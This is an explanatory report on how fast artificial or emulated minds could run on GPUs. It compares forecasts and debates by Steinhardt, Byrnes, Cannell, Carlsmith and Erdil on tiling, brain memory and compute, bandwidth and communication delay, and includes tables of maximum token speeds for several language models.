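Steinhardt applied the method to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, whose forward pass takes 160 multiplications in a row. He also allowed for the network between eight-GPU machines. If each machine can send 2 terabytes a second, the formula for a network-limited cluster gives 1.2 microseconds per multiplication. Imperfect utilisation and about 1.5 microseconds of delay raise this to 4 or 5 microseconds, so the whole pass takes about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with the 250 milliseconds or so a person takes to read a word.

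At that rate, the model would produce about 1,400 tokens a second, or 170 times as fast as inner speech. Steinhardt thought models of the time would need between 512 and 2,048 GPUs to run this way.

He made three main assumptions. The first was that GPUs divide matrices into tiles in the standard way, so a better scheme would make the pass faster. The second was that every important operation can use large batches efficiently, which he admitted was somewhat false because a transformer has to look back over each user's text separately. The third was that speed is always limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth or a machine's network bandwidth, never by the difficulty of routing data between distant machines.

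The result depends heavily on network bandwidth. Steinhardt's figure for a high-end system was two terabytes a second, but the table of GPU specifications he published a year later lists about 400 gigabytes a second for the A100. At that bandwidth, his formula gives 21 microseconds per multiplication even with perfect utilisation, so the pass takes at least 3.4 milliseconds, which is still about 35 times as fast as inner speech.

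Newer hardware does not automatically help an owner who wants full utilisation. At full utilisation, the time per multiplication rises with the square of the arithmetic rate and falls with the cube of memory bandwidth, and chip makers have raised arithmetic rates faster than bandwidth. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 needs 1.4 microseconds and an A100 needs 0.7. The H100 takes longer because it needs a larger tile to reach full utilisation, although it is faster on a tile of any given size.

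The assumption about routing is much harder to meet at brain scale. With 160 multiplications per pass and tiles of the size Steinhardt used, a network of 100 trillion weights would need about 600,000 machines, or nearly 5 million A100s. Each A100 would use about 42 MB of its 80 GB of memory. The formula gives the same 0.7 milliseconds as for Chinchilla, but that figure holds only if 5 million GPUs can exchange results as quickly as 512 can.

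### Five times human speed, or 125

In 2023, Steinhardt used the k² rule to forecast the speed of language models in 2030. He assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, the rate Korba found for inner speech. In April of that year, GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute and the smaller GPT-3.5 about 1,200. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a 50% chance that the speed would be between 0.5 and 20 times human speed. He chose five because he expected customers to gain little from anything faster.

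That speed assumes the operator gets as much total work as possible out of the GPUs. He argued that an operator willing to pay five times as much per operation (k = 5) could run the model 25 times faster (k²), at 125 times human speed. He thought the method would probably work up to a k² of at least 100.

The k² rule is doubtful at these speeds. Of the 4 or 5 microseconds that Steinhardt allowed for a multiplication on A100s, about 1.5 are delay, which smaller tiles don't shorten, so setting k to 5 would make the multiplication about three times faster instead of 25 times. Steinhardt said that the rule holds only until delay dominates, and Erdil found in *Inference economics of language models* (2025) that delay makes it fail.

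But the forecast doesn't depend on the rule. At 125 times human speed, a model produces about 1,050 tokens a second, or one every 0.95 milliseconds. Steinhardt calculated that Chinchilla could produce one every 0.7 milliseconds at ordinary utilisation, and specialised chips have since exceeded 1,050 tokens a second with a model of about Chinchilla's size. Tiling alone could provide most of the speedup, because operators in 2023 used it little. Steinhardt estimated that spreading GPT-3 over 72 machines instead of one would make it at least 30 times faster.

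He made a mistake when he converted speed into numbers of workers. He expected the developer of a 2030 model to have enough hardware to run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, which would do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. He wrote that the same hardware could run a fifth as many copies, 360,000, at 125 times human speed, which would increase the total work fivefold. Under his rule, it could run only 14,400 copies at that speed, and they would do a fifth as much work in total as the 1.8 million slower ones. Each copy would still get through a year of thought in three days.

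Steinhardt preferred to call such a model a sped-up worker rather than a sped-up human, because it would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### A brain in small cubes

Tiling suits networks built from large matrices. For simulating a brain neuron by neuron, the argument for speed relies instead on the brain's physical layout. In a forum debate about such emulations, one participant pointed out that nerve signals travel at only tens of metres a second and must pass through the space between their start and end points. An engineer could therefore divide the brain into small cubes and give each cube its own machine, which would exchange signals only with the six machines next to it. The participant guessed that a million machines might run the emulation 500,000 times faster than one.

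The proposal needs more processors but no faster ones, so it avoids one sceptic's objection that processors become less efficient the faster they run. The sceptic also cited Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a job that must run in sequence limit how much dividing up the rest can speed it up. Giving each of GPT-3's weights its own processor would not make the model 173 billion times faster. With one processor per neuron, nearly all the processors would spend nearly all their time waiting for signals from the others. Processors beyond that number could run additional brains but could not make any one brain faster.

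Another participant thought the volume of data would become the obstacle well before then. Each neuron has many synapses, and a signal can get from any part of the brain to any other in a few steps, so each machine might need data from most of the brain at every moment. Two machines running at double speed would then need four times as much data per second in total, because each would need all of it in half the time. In the participant's example, which used invented numbers, the gains ended at a threefold speed-up.

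The proponent answered that a cube needs only the data that crosses its faces, and the objector agreed that this makes the problem less severe. But the traffic grows with a cube's surface area, while the computation grows with its volume. Halving a cube's width divides its volume by eight but its surface area by only four, so the traffic per neuron doubles. As the cubes shrink, communication eventually outweighs computation.

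This effect is real but fairly mild. Suppose an owner uses 1,000 times as many machines to run the brain 1,000 times faster. Each machine's cube of the brain is then a tenth as wide and has a hundredth of the surface, but signals cross that surface 1,000 times as often. Each machine's traffic therefore grows tenfold, and a machine with that much spare capacity on its links could keep up. The objector concluded that any given hardware has a most efficient speed and doubted that running it ten times faster or slower would be worth the cost, but an owner who wants speed badly enough may pay anyway.

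Cannell's figures for the brain allow a rough estimate of the traffic between GPUs. At 10,000 synapses per neuron, a brain has about 10^10 neurons, and his total of 10^14 synaptic operations a second implies that each fires about once a second on average. Identifying one neuron among 10^10 takes five bytes, so a record of every firing comes to 50 gigabytes a second in real time. An H100's links carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, so they could support about 18 times real time even if every GPU had to receive every firing. If each GPU needed only a tenth of the firings, they could support 180 times.

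These figures cover the amount of data but not the delay in delivering it. They also apply only to networks wired like a brain. In a transformer, every output of a weight matrix can depend on every input, so the network can't be divided into cubes that exchange data only with their neighbours.

### A multiplier for every connection

The most extreme proposal is a network with its own multiplier for every connection, for which the chip engineer claimed a millionfold speed-up in a comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Erdil objected that the speed of light would limit a single huge chip to about 300 kHz. He added that a signal might have to cross the chip more than once per clock cycle, and that the layers of a language model have to wait for one another in any case.

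The engineer's worked example starts with a person reacting to an event in about 300 milliseconds. Signals travelling between eye, brain and hand take up part of that time, which leaves about 187 milliseconds for thought. If neurons work at 1 kHz, the signal can pass through at most 187 layers in that time. An artificial network with fast wiring could use nearly the full 300 milliseconds for those layers, or 300 nanoseconds if it ran a million times faster. If each layer takes ten clock ticks, the millionfold speed-up requires a 6.25 GHz clock. An H100 runs at about 1.75 GHz, which on the same assumptions would give a speed-up of about 280,000.

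The example allows for only one metre of cable, which light crosses in about 3 nanoseconds, but a brain-scale network would need more. At the engineer's count of multipliers per H100, 10^14 multipliers would take up roughly 0.18 square kilometres of silicon. If that silicon were laid flat and divided among 187 layers, each layer would be about 31 metres across. A signal that crossed every layer once would travel almost 6 kilometres, which takes light 19 microseconds. The speed-up would then be about 15,000, though stacking the chips would shorten the path and increase the speed-up.

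So the speed of light counts against a millionfold speed-up but easily permits a hundredfold one. Even Erdil's 300 kHz is 300 times the 1 kHz that the engineer allowed for the brain. The greater obstacle is the amount of hardware. A brain-scale version would take as many as 177 million H100s, and a single mind would use only the chips for one layer at a time.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, suggests a less wasteful design in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025). A manufacturer could build one finished model's weights permanently into a chip, run it at a very high clock rate and cool it in liquid. He guesses that this, combined with changes to the model itself, could cut the time to write a program from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. But his sketch also involves halving the model's size a dozen times, which would reduce a model of 70 billion weights to 17 million. Much of the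 gain would come from having less to compute, so the estimate doesn't apply to a network of 100 trillion weights.

For every design in this dispute, the number of chips needed for a given speed rises with the number of weights in the network. Byrnes doesn't think a human-level mind needs 100 trillion weights, and he estimates that a single gaming GPU could probably run such a mind at human speed.

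## How much a human-level mind must store and read

Byrnes's doubt about the 100 trillion weights is part of a wider disagreement over how much a brain stores. Published figures range from about 12.5 gigabytes to 2.5 petabytes, a factor of 200,000. The number of chips needed to hold that much data ranges from one to more than 30,000. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary almost as much, and the disagreement over memory grew out of them.

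### Counting spikes

The usual way to estimate the brain's computation is to count the signals that cross synapses each second and allow a number of arithmetic operations for each crossing. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calls this the mechanistic method. He consulted more than 30 experts and arrived at

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10^13 to 10^15 crossings a second

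His firing rate is at or below the bottom of the usual range of 1 to 100 Hz because it is an average over all neurons, including the quiet ones. Electrodes tend to pick up active cells, and by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Energy also limits the rate. By a 2003 calculation, neurons in the human cortex average 0.16 spikes a second, and an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

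In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Carlsmith used 100 operations as his upper figure. That covers a published estimate of 40 for modelling how a synapse's response changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves room for processes he may have missed. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

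A simulation must also compute when each neuron fires. There are about a thousand synapses per neuron, but a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives, while a simulation may update each neuron a thousand times a second. A simple integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 operations a second, or about 10^15 for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes about 1.2 million operations a second per neuron, or 10^17 for the brain.

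Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that it would take more than 10^21. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. But he assumed enough memory and bandwidth, and warned that we therefore can't tell from his figures which actual computers could do the job.

### 10^14 operations or 10^17

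In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes lowers the top of the range. He thinks 10^14 synapses is much better supported than 10^15, which he traces to an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounded several figures up at once. Allowing one operation per spike, he gets at most 10^14 operations a second. He considers even this a very conservative upper bound, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't need to imitate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator.

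In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, generally ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to make his emulator run at full speed on a 3 GHz PC, which had a clock a thousand times faster. Less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s.

These examples show that exact imitation can be very wasteful, but not how much could be saved on a brain, because nobody yet knows the brain's algorithm. Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for his guess of a factor of 100. The first doubt he lists is that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale.

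In the comments, Cannell accepted the figure of 10^14 synaptic spikes a second but said that a GPU would need about 10^17 operations a second to reproduce them. Cortical neurons connect to at most a tenth of the neighbours they could connect to. A matrix with an entry for every possible connection would therefore have at least 10^15 entries, mostly zeros, and a GPU would have to multiply all of them 100 times a second.

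The two men therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand while agreeing on how busy the brain is. A factor of 10 comes from connections that don't exist and a factor of 100 from connections that are silent, since a synapse that carries one spike a second is idle in 99 of every 100 steps. (Cannell's essay of April 2023 used 10^16, so he wasn't firmly attached to the exact figure.)

Even 10^17 operations a second would take only about 50 H100s at full use, while holding 100 terabytes would take 1,250. A computer engineer in the same discussion made a similar calculation for 68 trillion connections, each updated 1,000 times a second. He estimated that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but that even 48 would hold only about 5% of the weights. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips,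 not processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

### How many bits a synapse holds

Most estimates of the brain's memory multiply the number of synapses by the information in each. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* gives a count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, which would hold 180 to 320 terabytes at one byte each. Its best guess is lower, 10 to 100 terabytes, which it reports is the common view among computational neuroscientists. Not all synapses appear to store information, and those that do may not be fully independent.

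The best-known measurement of how much a synapse can store comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), which used electron microscopy to reconstruct a small piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. The researchers looked for places where one nerve fibre made two or more contacts with the same branch of another neuron. Such synapses have had the same history of signals, so learning should have made them equally large, and any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is. The more closely they match, the more distinct sizes a synapse can have. Because size closely tracks strength, the measurements implied at least 4.7 bits per synapse, enough to distinguish 26 strengths.

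If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, 10^14 synapses would hold 59 terabytes, and the larger number of synapses that AI Impacts estimates would hold 106 to 188 terabytes. But other figures Carlsmith collected go as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse. At that figure, 10^14 synapses would hold about 3 terabytes.

The brain may also be unable to use all the differences that a microscope can detect. The theoretical paper *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* distinguishes what an ideal observer could learn by inspecting a synapse from what a network could safely store and retrieve through its own spikes. Retrieval is noisy because signals cross a synapse only 10 to 20% of the time, according to Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought* (2016). In *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, Bartol says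 "we are still a long way off" from a precise figure for the whole brain.

Cannell has also lowered his estimate. In 2022 he put the brain's capacity at 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, which is 10 bits for each of 10^14 synapses. He later wrote that this was probably too high, because even the larger synapses seemed to store only about 5 bits, and a typical one probably held less than 1 because it transmits so unreliably that it "only barely exists in a probabilistic sense". In April 2023 he used 10 terabytes, which works out to 0.8 bits per synapse.

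The 2.5-petabyte estimate at the top of the range has much weaker support. In *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?*, a magazine's answer to a reader's question, the psychologist Paul Reber starts with a billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or a trillion connections, a hundredth of the usual count. He then says that neurons combine so that each helps with many memories, which raises the capacity "exponentially" to around 2.5 petabytes, but he shows no calculation. His total would require each of the trillion connections to store 20,000 bits, more than 4,000 times Bartol's measurement. Even with 10^14 synapses, each would have to store 200 bits.

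A file of that size could still be necessary to record the connections between neurons. The brain stores information in the pattern of these connections as well as in their strength. *Cellular computation and cognition* estimates that if each of 10^10 cortical neurons could make or break connections with just 10 others, the wiring alone could store 10^11 bits. A computer that simulates the brain also needs a record of the wiring, whether or not the wiring represents anything the person has learned. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reported that the synaptic weights for his simulation would have taken up 10,000 terabytes, four times Reber's figure. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

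### How much a person knows

Byrnes instead starts from how much an adult has learned. He thinks that at least a tenth or so of the cortex mainly stores things that a language model of 2022 also stored, such as grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which he guesses could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 stores about 100 times as much of this kind of material as any person. That implies about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of a person's cortex, and about 10 gigabytes for all of it.

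That is roughly 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes before rounding. As a check, Byrnes calculated that this equals permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seemed to him, if anything, too high.

On this estimate, the brain uses a thousand synapses for every bit it has learned. Byrnes explains that a synapse calculates as well as stores. If one piece of knowledge is used in 1,000 different calculations, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to hold it, whereas a computer can store it once and use it 1,000 times. The clearest example is the visual cortex. It can't share weights across a picture as a convolutional network does, so each of its hundreds of thousands of small columns has to learn edge detection for itself. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes has no equally clear explanation for most of the rest.

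One commenter objected that he had assumed his conclusion. The estimate works only if a 2022 language model already had everything needed for human-level language, and the capacity needed to match a person is the hardest part of the question. The objection is fair because the factor of 100 between GPT-3 and a person is a guess about two unmeasured quantities, and any error in it carries through to the result.

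Byrnes published two corrections in June 2024. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the compressed text would take up about 3 gigabytes, possibly much more, and raised his limit on how much a brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100.

The other correction was to distinguish stored information from storage capacity. A model with 100 billion parameters that has trained on a single token has enormous capacity but has stored almost no information. Byrnes had come to think that spare capacity is important for learning. The cortex might use a small part of its memory for what a person believes and the rest to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why developers get better results from training a large model and then compressing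 it than from training a small one. It also means that a mind that keeps learning may need much more memory than its knowledge takes up.

Byrnes thinks a human-level AI would have to keep learning. But he guesses that unlikely hypotheses matter for less than 1% of the brain's synaptic activity, and that a compact store of active beliefs could handle the rest.

### One gaming card or a hundred

By these figures, one RTX 4090 looks about sufficient to run a mind. The card does 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second, close to Byrnes's limit of 10^14. Its memory has room for 10 gigabytes, which its bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes a second lets it read 100 times a second. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such card would be enough for a human-level mind at human speed. By human-level he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allowed researchers a few years to make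 the algorithm efficient.

He also doubts that a mind needs to read its whole memory at every step. People often fail to recall something until a hint reminds them, which wouldn't happen if the brain searched everything it knew several times a second. Most of what a person knows is probably inactive at any moment.

Cannell replied with the estimate of 100 cards given earlier. That estimate is based on bandwidth, because a single mind needs about one new byte from memory for every operation. He agreed that the brain's true information content is probably much smaller than 10^14 bytes but considered this irrelevant, because a circuit that runs efficiently is never compressed as tightly as possible.

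Cannell's example is a computer's record of a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can store the scene in very little space, but it must use all its weights to compute the colour of a single point. A tree or lookup table takes much more space, but the colour can be found by reading a few entries. He thinks the brain resembles the lookup table and language models resemble the compact network. If so, compressing a brain's contents to 10 gigabytes would increase the work needed to use them.

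Byrnes answered that if the brain used its extra synapses to save work, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He compared 0.3 seconds of activity in a tenth of the cortex, about 3 × 10^12 operations, with one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, about 3 × 10^11 operations. By this estimate, GPT-3 was ten times more efficient. Cannell estimated 8 × 10^11 operations for the two passes and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the brain activity, which makes them roughly equal. The comparison assumes that the brain activity and the two passes accomplish a similar amount of thinking, which neither man could show.

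Cannell also explained why brains and language models might have ended up so different. A brain can easily have many synapses but has only one lifetime to learn, so it does well to be large and learn quickly from little data. A GPU has little memory, but developers have plenty of text, so they train smaller models for longer. If he is right, an artificial mind could match a person's abilities with far fewer than 100 trillion weights, given enough data. This supports Byrnes on how much memory a mind needs, but not on how often the mind must read that memory.

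Byrnes says his corrections barely changed his odds, but they weaken the case for a single card. A mind of 100 gigabytes, his new upper limit, would need five of the 24-gigabyte cards, which could read it 50 times a second instead of 100. He could keep the dormant part in the PC's slower ordinary memory if that knowledge can be retrieved more slowly. He concedes that memory bandwidth might be a serious constraint after all, but expects future researchers to find ways around it.

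### Reading only the active synapses

Cannell's figure of 100 GPUs for bandwidth assumes that the machine fetches a weight only when a spike arrives, while the figure of 10^17 operations for a dense matrix assumes that it processes every weight at every step. For a single mind on full chips, this choice makes a hundredfold difference.

A network with 10^14 synapses, one byte per weight and one spike per synapse per second must read 10^14 bytes a second to run in real time, if it reads only the active synapses. Thirty H100s have that much bandwidth, but storing the weights takes 1,250, which can read 4.2 × 10^15 bytes a second, enough for 42 times real time. If the same chips read every weight at each step, they reach only the 0.4 times real time given earlier. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, one spike per synapse every ten seconds, reading only the active synapses would raise the limit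 to 420 times real time.

Mishra (2026), in *The Dimensionality Gap*, a preprint without peer review, presents bandwidth as a barrier to running a brain on GPUs. The calculation is

86 billion neurons × 7,000 connections × 1 spike a second × 8 bytes = 4.8 × 10^15 bytes a second

This is about 1,400 times the bandwidth of an H100. But a synapse record of 8 bytes takes up more storage as well as more bandwidth. The network would fill 4.8 petabytes, so it would need 60,000 H100s just to hold it, and they would again have 42 times the bandwidth that real time requires. (The calculation also implies 6 × 10^14 synapses, six times the number the preprint gives elsewhere.)

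A more serious problem is that the active synapses are scattered through memory. A GPU fetches data in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so a program that needs a single byte from a block wastes 97% of the transfer. Mishra estimates that scattered access achieves only about 1 to 10% of peak bandwidth. This would reduce the limit from 42 times real time to between 0.4 and 4 times, and at the lower end, reading everything in order would be just as fast.

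Careful programming can recover some of the loss. If each chip stores all its synapses from one sending neuron side by side, it can read them together when that neuron fires. If a neuron's 10,000 synapses were spread at random over 1,250 chips, each chip would hold about eight of them, which would fill a quarter of a 32-byte block. Most connections in real brains are short, so a chip that holds one region would have more synapses to read together. But the chip must then add each weight to a different receiving neuron, and those neurons are scattered in memory. Mishra's percentages may be too pessimistic for a well-organised program, but the preprint does not test a network wired like a brain.

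The lists also take up space, because they must include an identifier for the receiving neuron with each weight. A dense matrix doesn't need these identifiers, since a weight's position shows which two neurons it connects. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) models the storage needed to map every human synapse, and even the simplest of its three models records an identifier for the neuron and the nerve ending on each side. A simulation needs less. Identifying one neuron among the tens of millions on a chip takes three or four bytes, so each one-byte weight becomes a record of four or five bytes, and the total grows from 100 terabytes to 400 or 500. That is still about half of what a dense matrix with 10^15 entries would take.

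GPUs also do their fastest arithmetic on whole blocks of numbers, so irregular activity saves little work unless entire blocks are silent. If one neuron in 100 fires at random at each step, and the software handles neurons in groups of 64, the chance that a whole group is silent is 0.99^64, or 53%. The chip must process the other 47% of groups in full, which reduces a potential hundredfold saving to about twofold.

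An artificial mind doesn't have to copy this irregularity. Mixture-of-experts models already leave most of their weights unread, and each expert is a large block that the chip can read in order at nearly full speed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them, or 3%, for each token. A mind designed to suit the hardware could therefore keep much of the benefit that a faithful brain simulation would lose.

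### Three sizes of mind

The table applies both reading rates to three memory sizes, using the smallest number of H100s that can hold each. In the dense case, the chips read the whole memory at each of the 100 steps in a second of brain time. In the sparse case, they read 1% of it at each step, which adds up to one full reading per second of brain time. The sparse column also covers a layered network that does a second's worth of thought in a single pass.

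| Memory | Basis | H100s to hold it | Full readings per second | Speed limit, dense (× real time) | Speed limit, sparse (× real time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 GB | Byrnes's original limit for learned information | 1 | 268 | 2.7 | 268 |
| 100 TB | One byte for each of 10^14 synapses | 1,250 | 42 | 0.4 | 42 |
| 2.5 PB | Reber's figure | 31,250 | 42 | 0.4 | 42 |

These upper limits account only for bandwidth and ignore scattered reads and the time chips spend exchanging results. In the first row, arithmetic would limit the speed well before it reached 268 times real time, because at Byrnes's 10^14 operations a second, one H100 can do enough arithmetic for about 20 times real time.

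The speed limit is the same for a mind of 100 terabytes as for one of 2.5 petabytes, because either would fill the memory of the chips that hold it. Uncertainty about memory size therefore mainly affects the price and communication. The amount a mind must read at each step is also uncertain, and the speed limit varies a hundredfold across the range of estimates.

Today's models lie between the first two rows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis described OpenAI's clusters as 16 groups of eight GPUs, with about 130 billion parameters in each group, roughly 2 trillion in total. At one byte per parameter, they would take up about 2 terabytes. That is a fiftieth of the 100 terabytes for a brain-scale network and 160 times Byrnes's 12.5 gigabytes.

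The most direct evidence of how much memory a human-level mind needs would be an AI system of known size that could do everything a skilled person can, including learning new work as it goes. If a system with 2 trillion parameters could do this, 100 trillion would be unnecessary, and developers could then look for the minimum by compressing the model until its abilities began to fail. Language models already store far more facts than any person knows, so tests of knowledge alone wouldn't settle how much memory is needed. Byrnes thinks the human advantage lies in working out how to do something unfamiliar, and he and Cannell disagree about how much memory that takes.

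Neuroscience could narrow the range for faithful copies of a brain. Bartol's measurement comes from one region of a rat's brain, and his team planned to find out whether the pattern holds elsewhere. It would also help to know how many of those 4.7 bits a working network can retrieve. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend complete emulations of worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish, which researchers could use to find out which biological details affect behaviour. If a simulation needs only the wiring and a rough strength for each synapse, a few hundred terabytes would be enough for a human brain. Each further variable per synapse would add at least another 100 terabytes.

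## How communication delay caps the speed-up

The speed limits in the last table come from memory bandwidth alone, and spreading the weights over more chips raises them. But the chips have to stop after each multiplication to combine their partial results, and these stops get longer with more chips. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil combined both effects in one formula. It implies that every model runs fastest at a certain number of GPUs, and that adding more slows it down.

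### Less reading, more waiting

When 16 GPUs hold a weight matrix as a four-by-four grid of tiles, the four GPUs in each row must add up their partial results and share the totals before the next multiplication can begin. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. If the four GPUs form a ring, adding up the partial results takes three hops, and sharing the totals takes three more. A square grid of N GPUs has √N in each row, so an all-reduce takes 2 × (√N − 1) hops. Erdil estimated that one hop takes about a microsecond.

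A transformer layer has four multiplications that must run in sequence. Two belong to the attention mechanism, which looks back over earlier text, and two to the feedforward block that follows it. When many GPUs share the work, each multiplication ends with an exchange. The time per token is then

time per token = 2D × (√N − 1) + T / N

D = layers × exchanges per layer × time per hop

T = bytes of weights / memory bandwidth of one GPU

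The first term is the time spent waiting for exchanges, and the second is the time spent reading weights. T is the time one GPU would take to read the whole model. The formula assumes a batch small enough that the arithmetic takes no longer than reading the weights.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and, at 16 bits per weight, takes up 140 GB. With H100s, D is 0.32 milliseconds and T is 42 milliseconds, which gives these speeds:

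| GPUs | Exchanges (ms) | Reading (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.04 | 51 |

With 1,000 GPUs, reading the weights takes almost no time, but the model runs at a third of the speed it had on eight.

### The fastest arrangement

Setting the derivative of the formula with respect to N to zero gives the best number of GPUs and the shortest possible time:

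N = (T / D)^(2/3)

shortest time = 3 × D^(2/3) × T^(1/3) − 2D

For a large model the last term is small, so the GPUs spend nearly two thirds of each pass on exchanges and the rest on reading from memory. Halving the time per hop shortens the pass by about 37%, while doubling the memory bandwidth shortens it by 21%. Once a model is spread this widely, a faster network therefore helps more than faster memory.

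Erdil calculated the maximum speed of five models on H100s. The last column compares it with inner speech, at 8 tokens a second.

| Model | Parameters | Best number of GPUs | Maximum tokens per second | × real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 11 | 966 | 121 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 26 | 234 | 29 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 42 | 148 | 19 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 79 | 86 | 11 |
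| GPT-4 (reported design) | about 2 trillion | 173 | 56 | 7 |

The formula assumes that a model reads all its weights for every token, so the GPT-4 figure does not include any savings from GPT-4's reported mixture-of-experts design.

### The square-root rule

Speed falls much more slowly than size grows in this table. The shortest time per token grows only as the cube root of the reading time T, because a larger model can use more GPUs. But larger models also tend to have more layers, and each layer adds exchanges. In a family of models that DeepMind trained in 2022, the number of layers D grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters. With that relationship, the shortest time grows as the square root of the number of parameters, because D^(2/3) contributes a sixth root and T^(1/3) a cube root. A model with 100 times as many parameters therefore takes about ten times as long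 per token.

Erdil checked this rule against measurements that Reiner Pope and colleagues at Google published in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*. They ran three sizes of Google's PaLM model on the company's TPU chips. From their chart, Erdil read best times of 4 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 for the 62-billion and 32 for the 540-billion. Starting from 4 milliseconds, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 for the larger two. Pope and colleagues had also estimated an approximately square-root relationship from the same chart.

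In their tests, the largest PaLM took 36.9 milliseconds per token with 16-bit weights and 28.5 with 8-bit weights. Halving the bytes therefore cut the time by 23%, close to the 21% that the cube-root formula predicts. The 64 chips in the 8-bit test could have read the weights in about 7 milliseconds, so most of the 28.5 milliseconds was spent on something other than reading weights.

The Google team and Erdil seem to disagree about the effect of adding chips because they counted different parts of communication time. The Google team counted the time to send the data. They calculated that cutting matrices in both directions makes this time fall with the square root of the number of chips, since each chip handles a smaller piece, so adding chips always helps. Erdil's term is the fixed delay per hop, which doesn't shrink as the pieces get smaller.

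The evidence for the rule is still limited to three models from one family and a rough match with the speeds of commercial services. Erdil warns against relying too heavily on this match, because the formula leaves out several effects that should slow large models further, and these seem to cancel out in practice.

### What the simple formula omits

The simple formula leaves out the key-value cache, so it applies only to short texts. It also assumes that the links have unlimited bandwidth, that starting an exchange takes no time, and that the GPUs reach their advertised memory speed.

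Erdil's full model drops these assumptions. It adds the time to read the cache, the bandwidth of the links, and 4 microseconds to launch each multiplication, and it assumes that GPUs sustain only 75% of their advertised memory bandwidth. It also replaces the ring with a tree, in which results combine in pairs, then in pairs of pairs. The delay of one exchange becomes

6.8 µs + 1.2 µs × (√(GPUs per machine) − 1) + 10 µs × log₂(√(number of machines))

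The delay now grows with the logarithm of the number of machines, much more slowly than with the square root, but every exchange takes 6.8 microseconds to start.

For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, the full model gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second on 24 H100s, about half what the simple formula gives. On V100s, which are two generations older, the maximum is 105. Memory bandwidth nearly quadrupled from the V100 to the H100, but the maximum speed rose by only 45%.

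The full model also corrects the simple formula's implausibly low cost for speed. The links can't carry a full batch's data quickly enough in the fastest arrangement, so an operator who wants speed has to use smaller batches, and each user pays for more of the machine. The simple formula assumes the GPUs can still process a full batch, so its fastest arrangement costs only about three times as much per token as its cheapest.

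### A hundred trillion weights

We can extend the simple formula to a brain-scale transformer with 8-bit weights. PaLM has 118 layers, so by the fourth-root relationship a model with 100 trillion parameters would have about 435. If we round this to 400, D is 1.6 milliseconds and T is 30 seconds. The shortest time per token is then 125 milliseconds, or 8 tokens a second, on about 710 H100s.

Those 710 GPUs couldn't hold the model, which needs at least 1,250. With 1,250, the formula gives about 7.5 tokens a second, close to the speed of inner speech. Spreading the weights over 12,500 GPUs would reduce the speed to 2.8 tokens a second, although each GPU could then read its share in 2.4 milliseconds.

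The full model's delay formula gives a similar answer. The fastest arrangement would use about 3,500 H100s and produce about 10 tokens a second.

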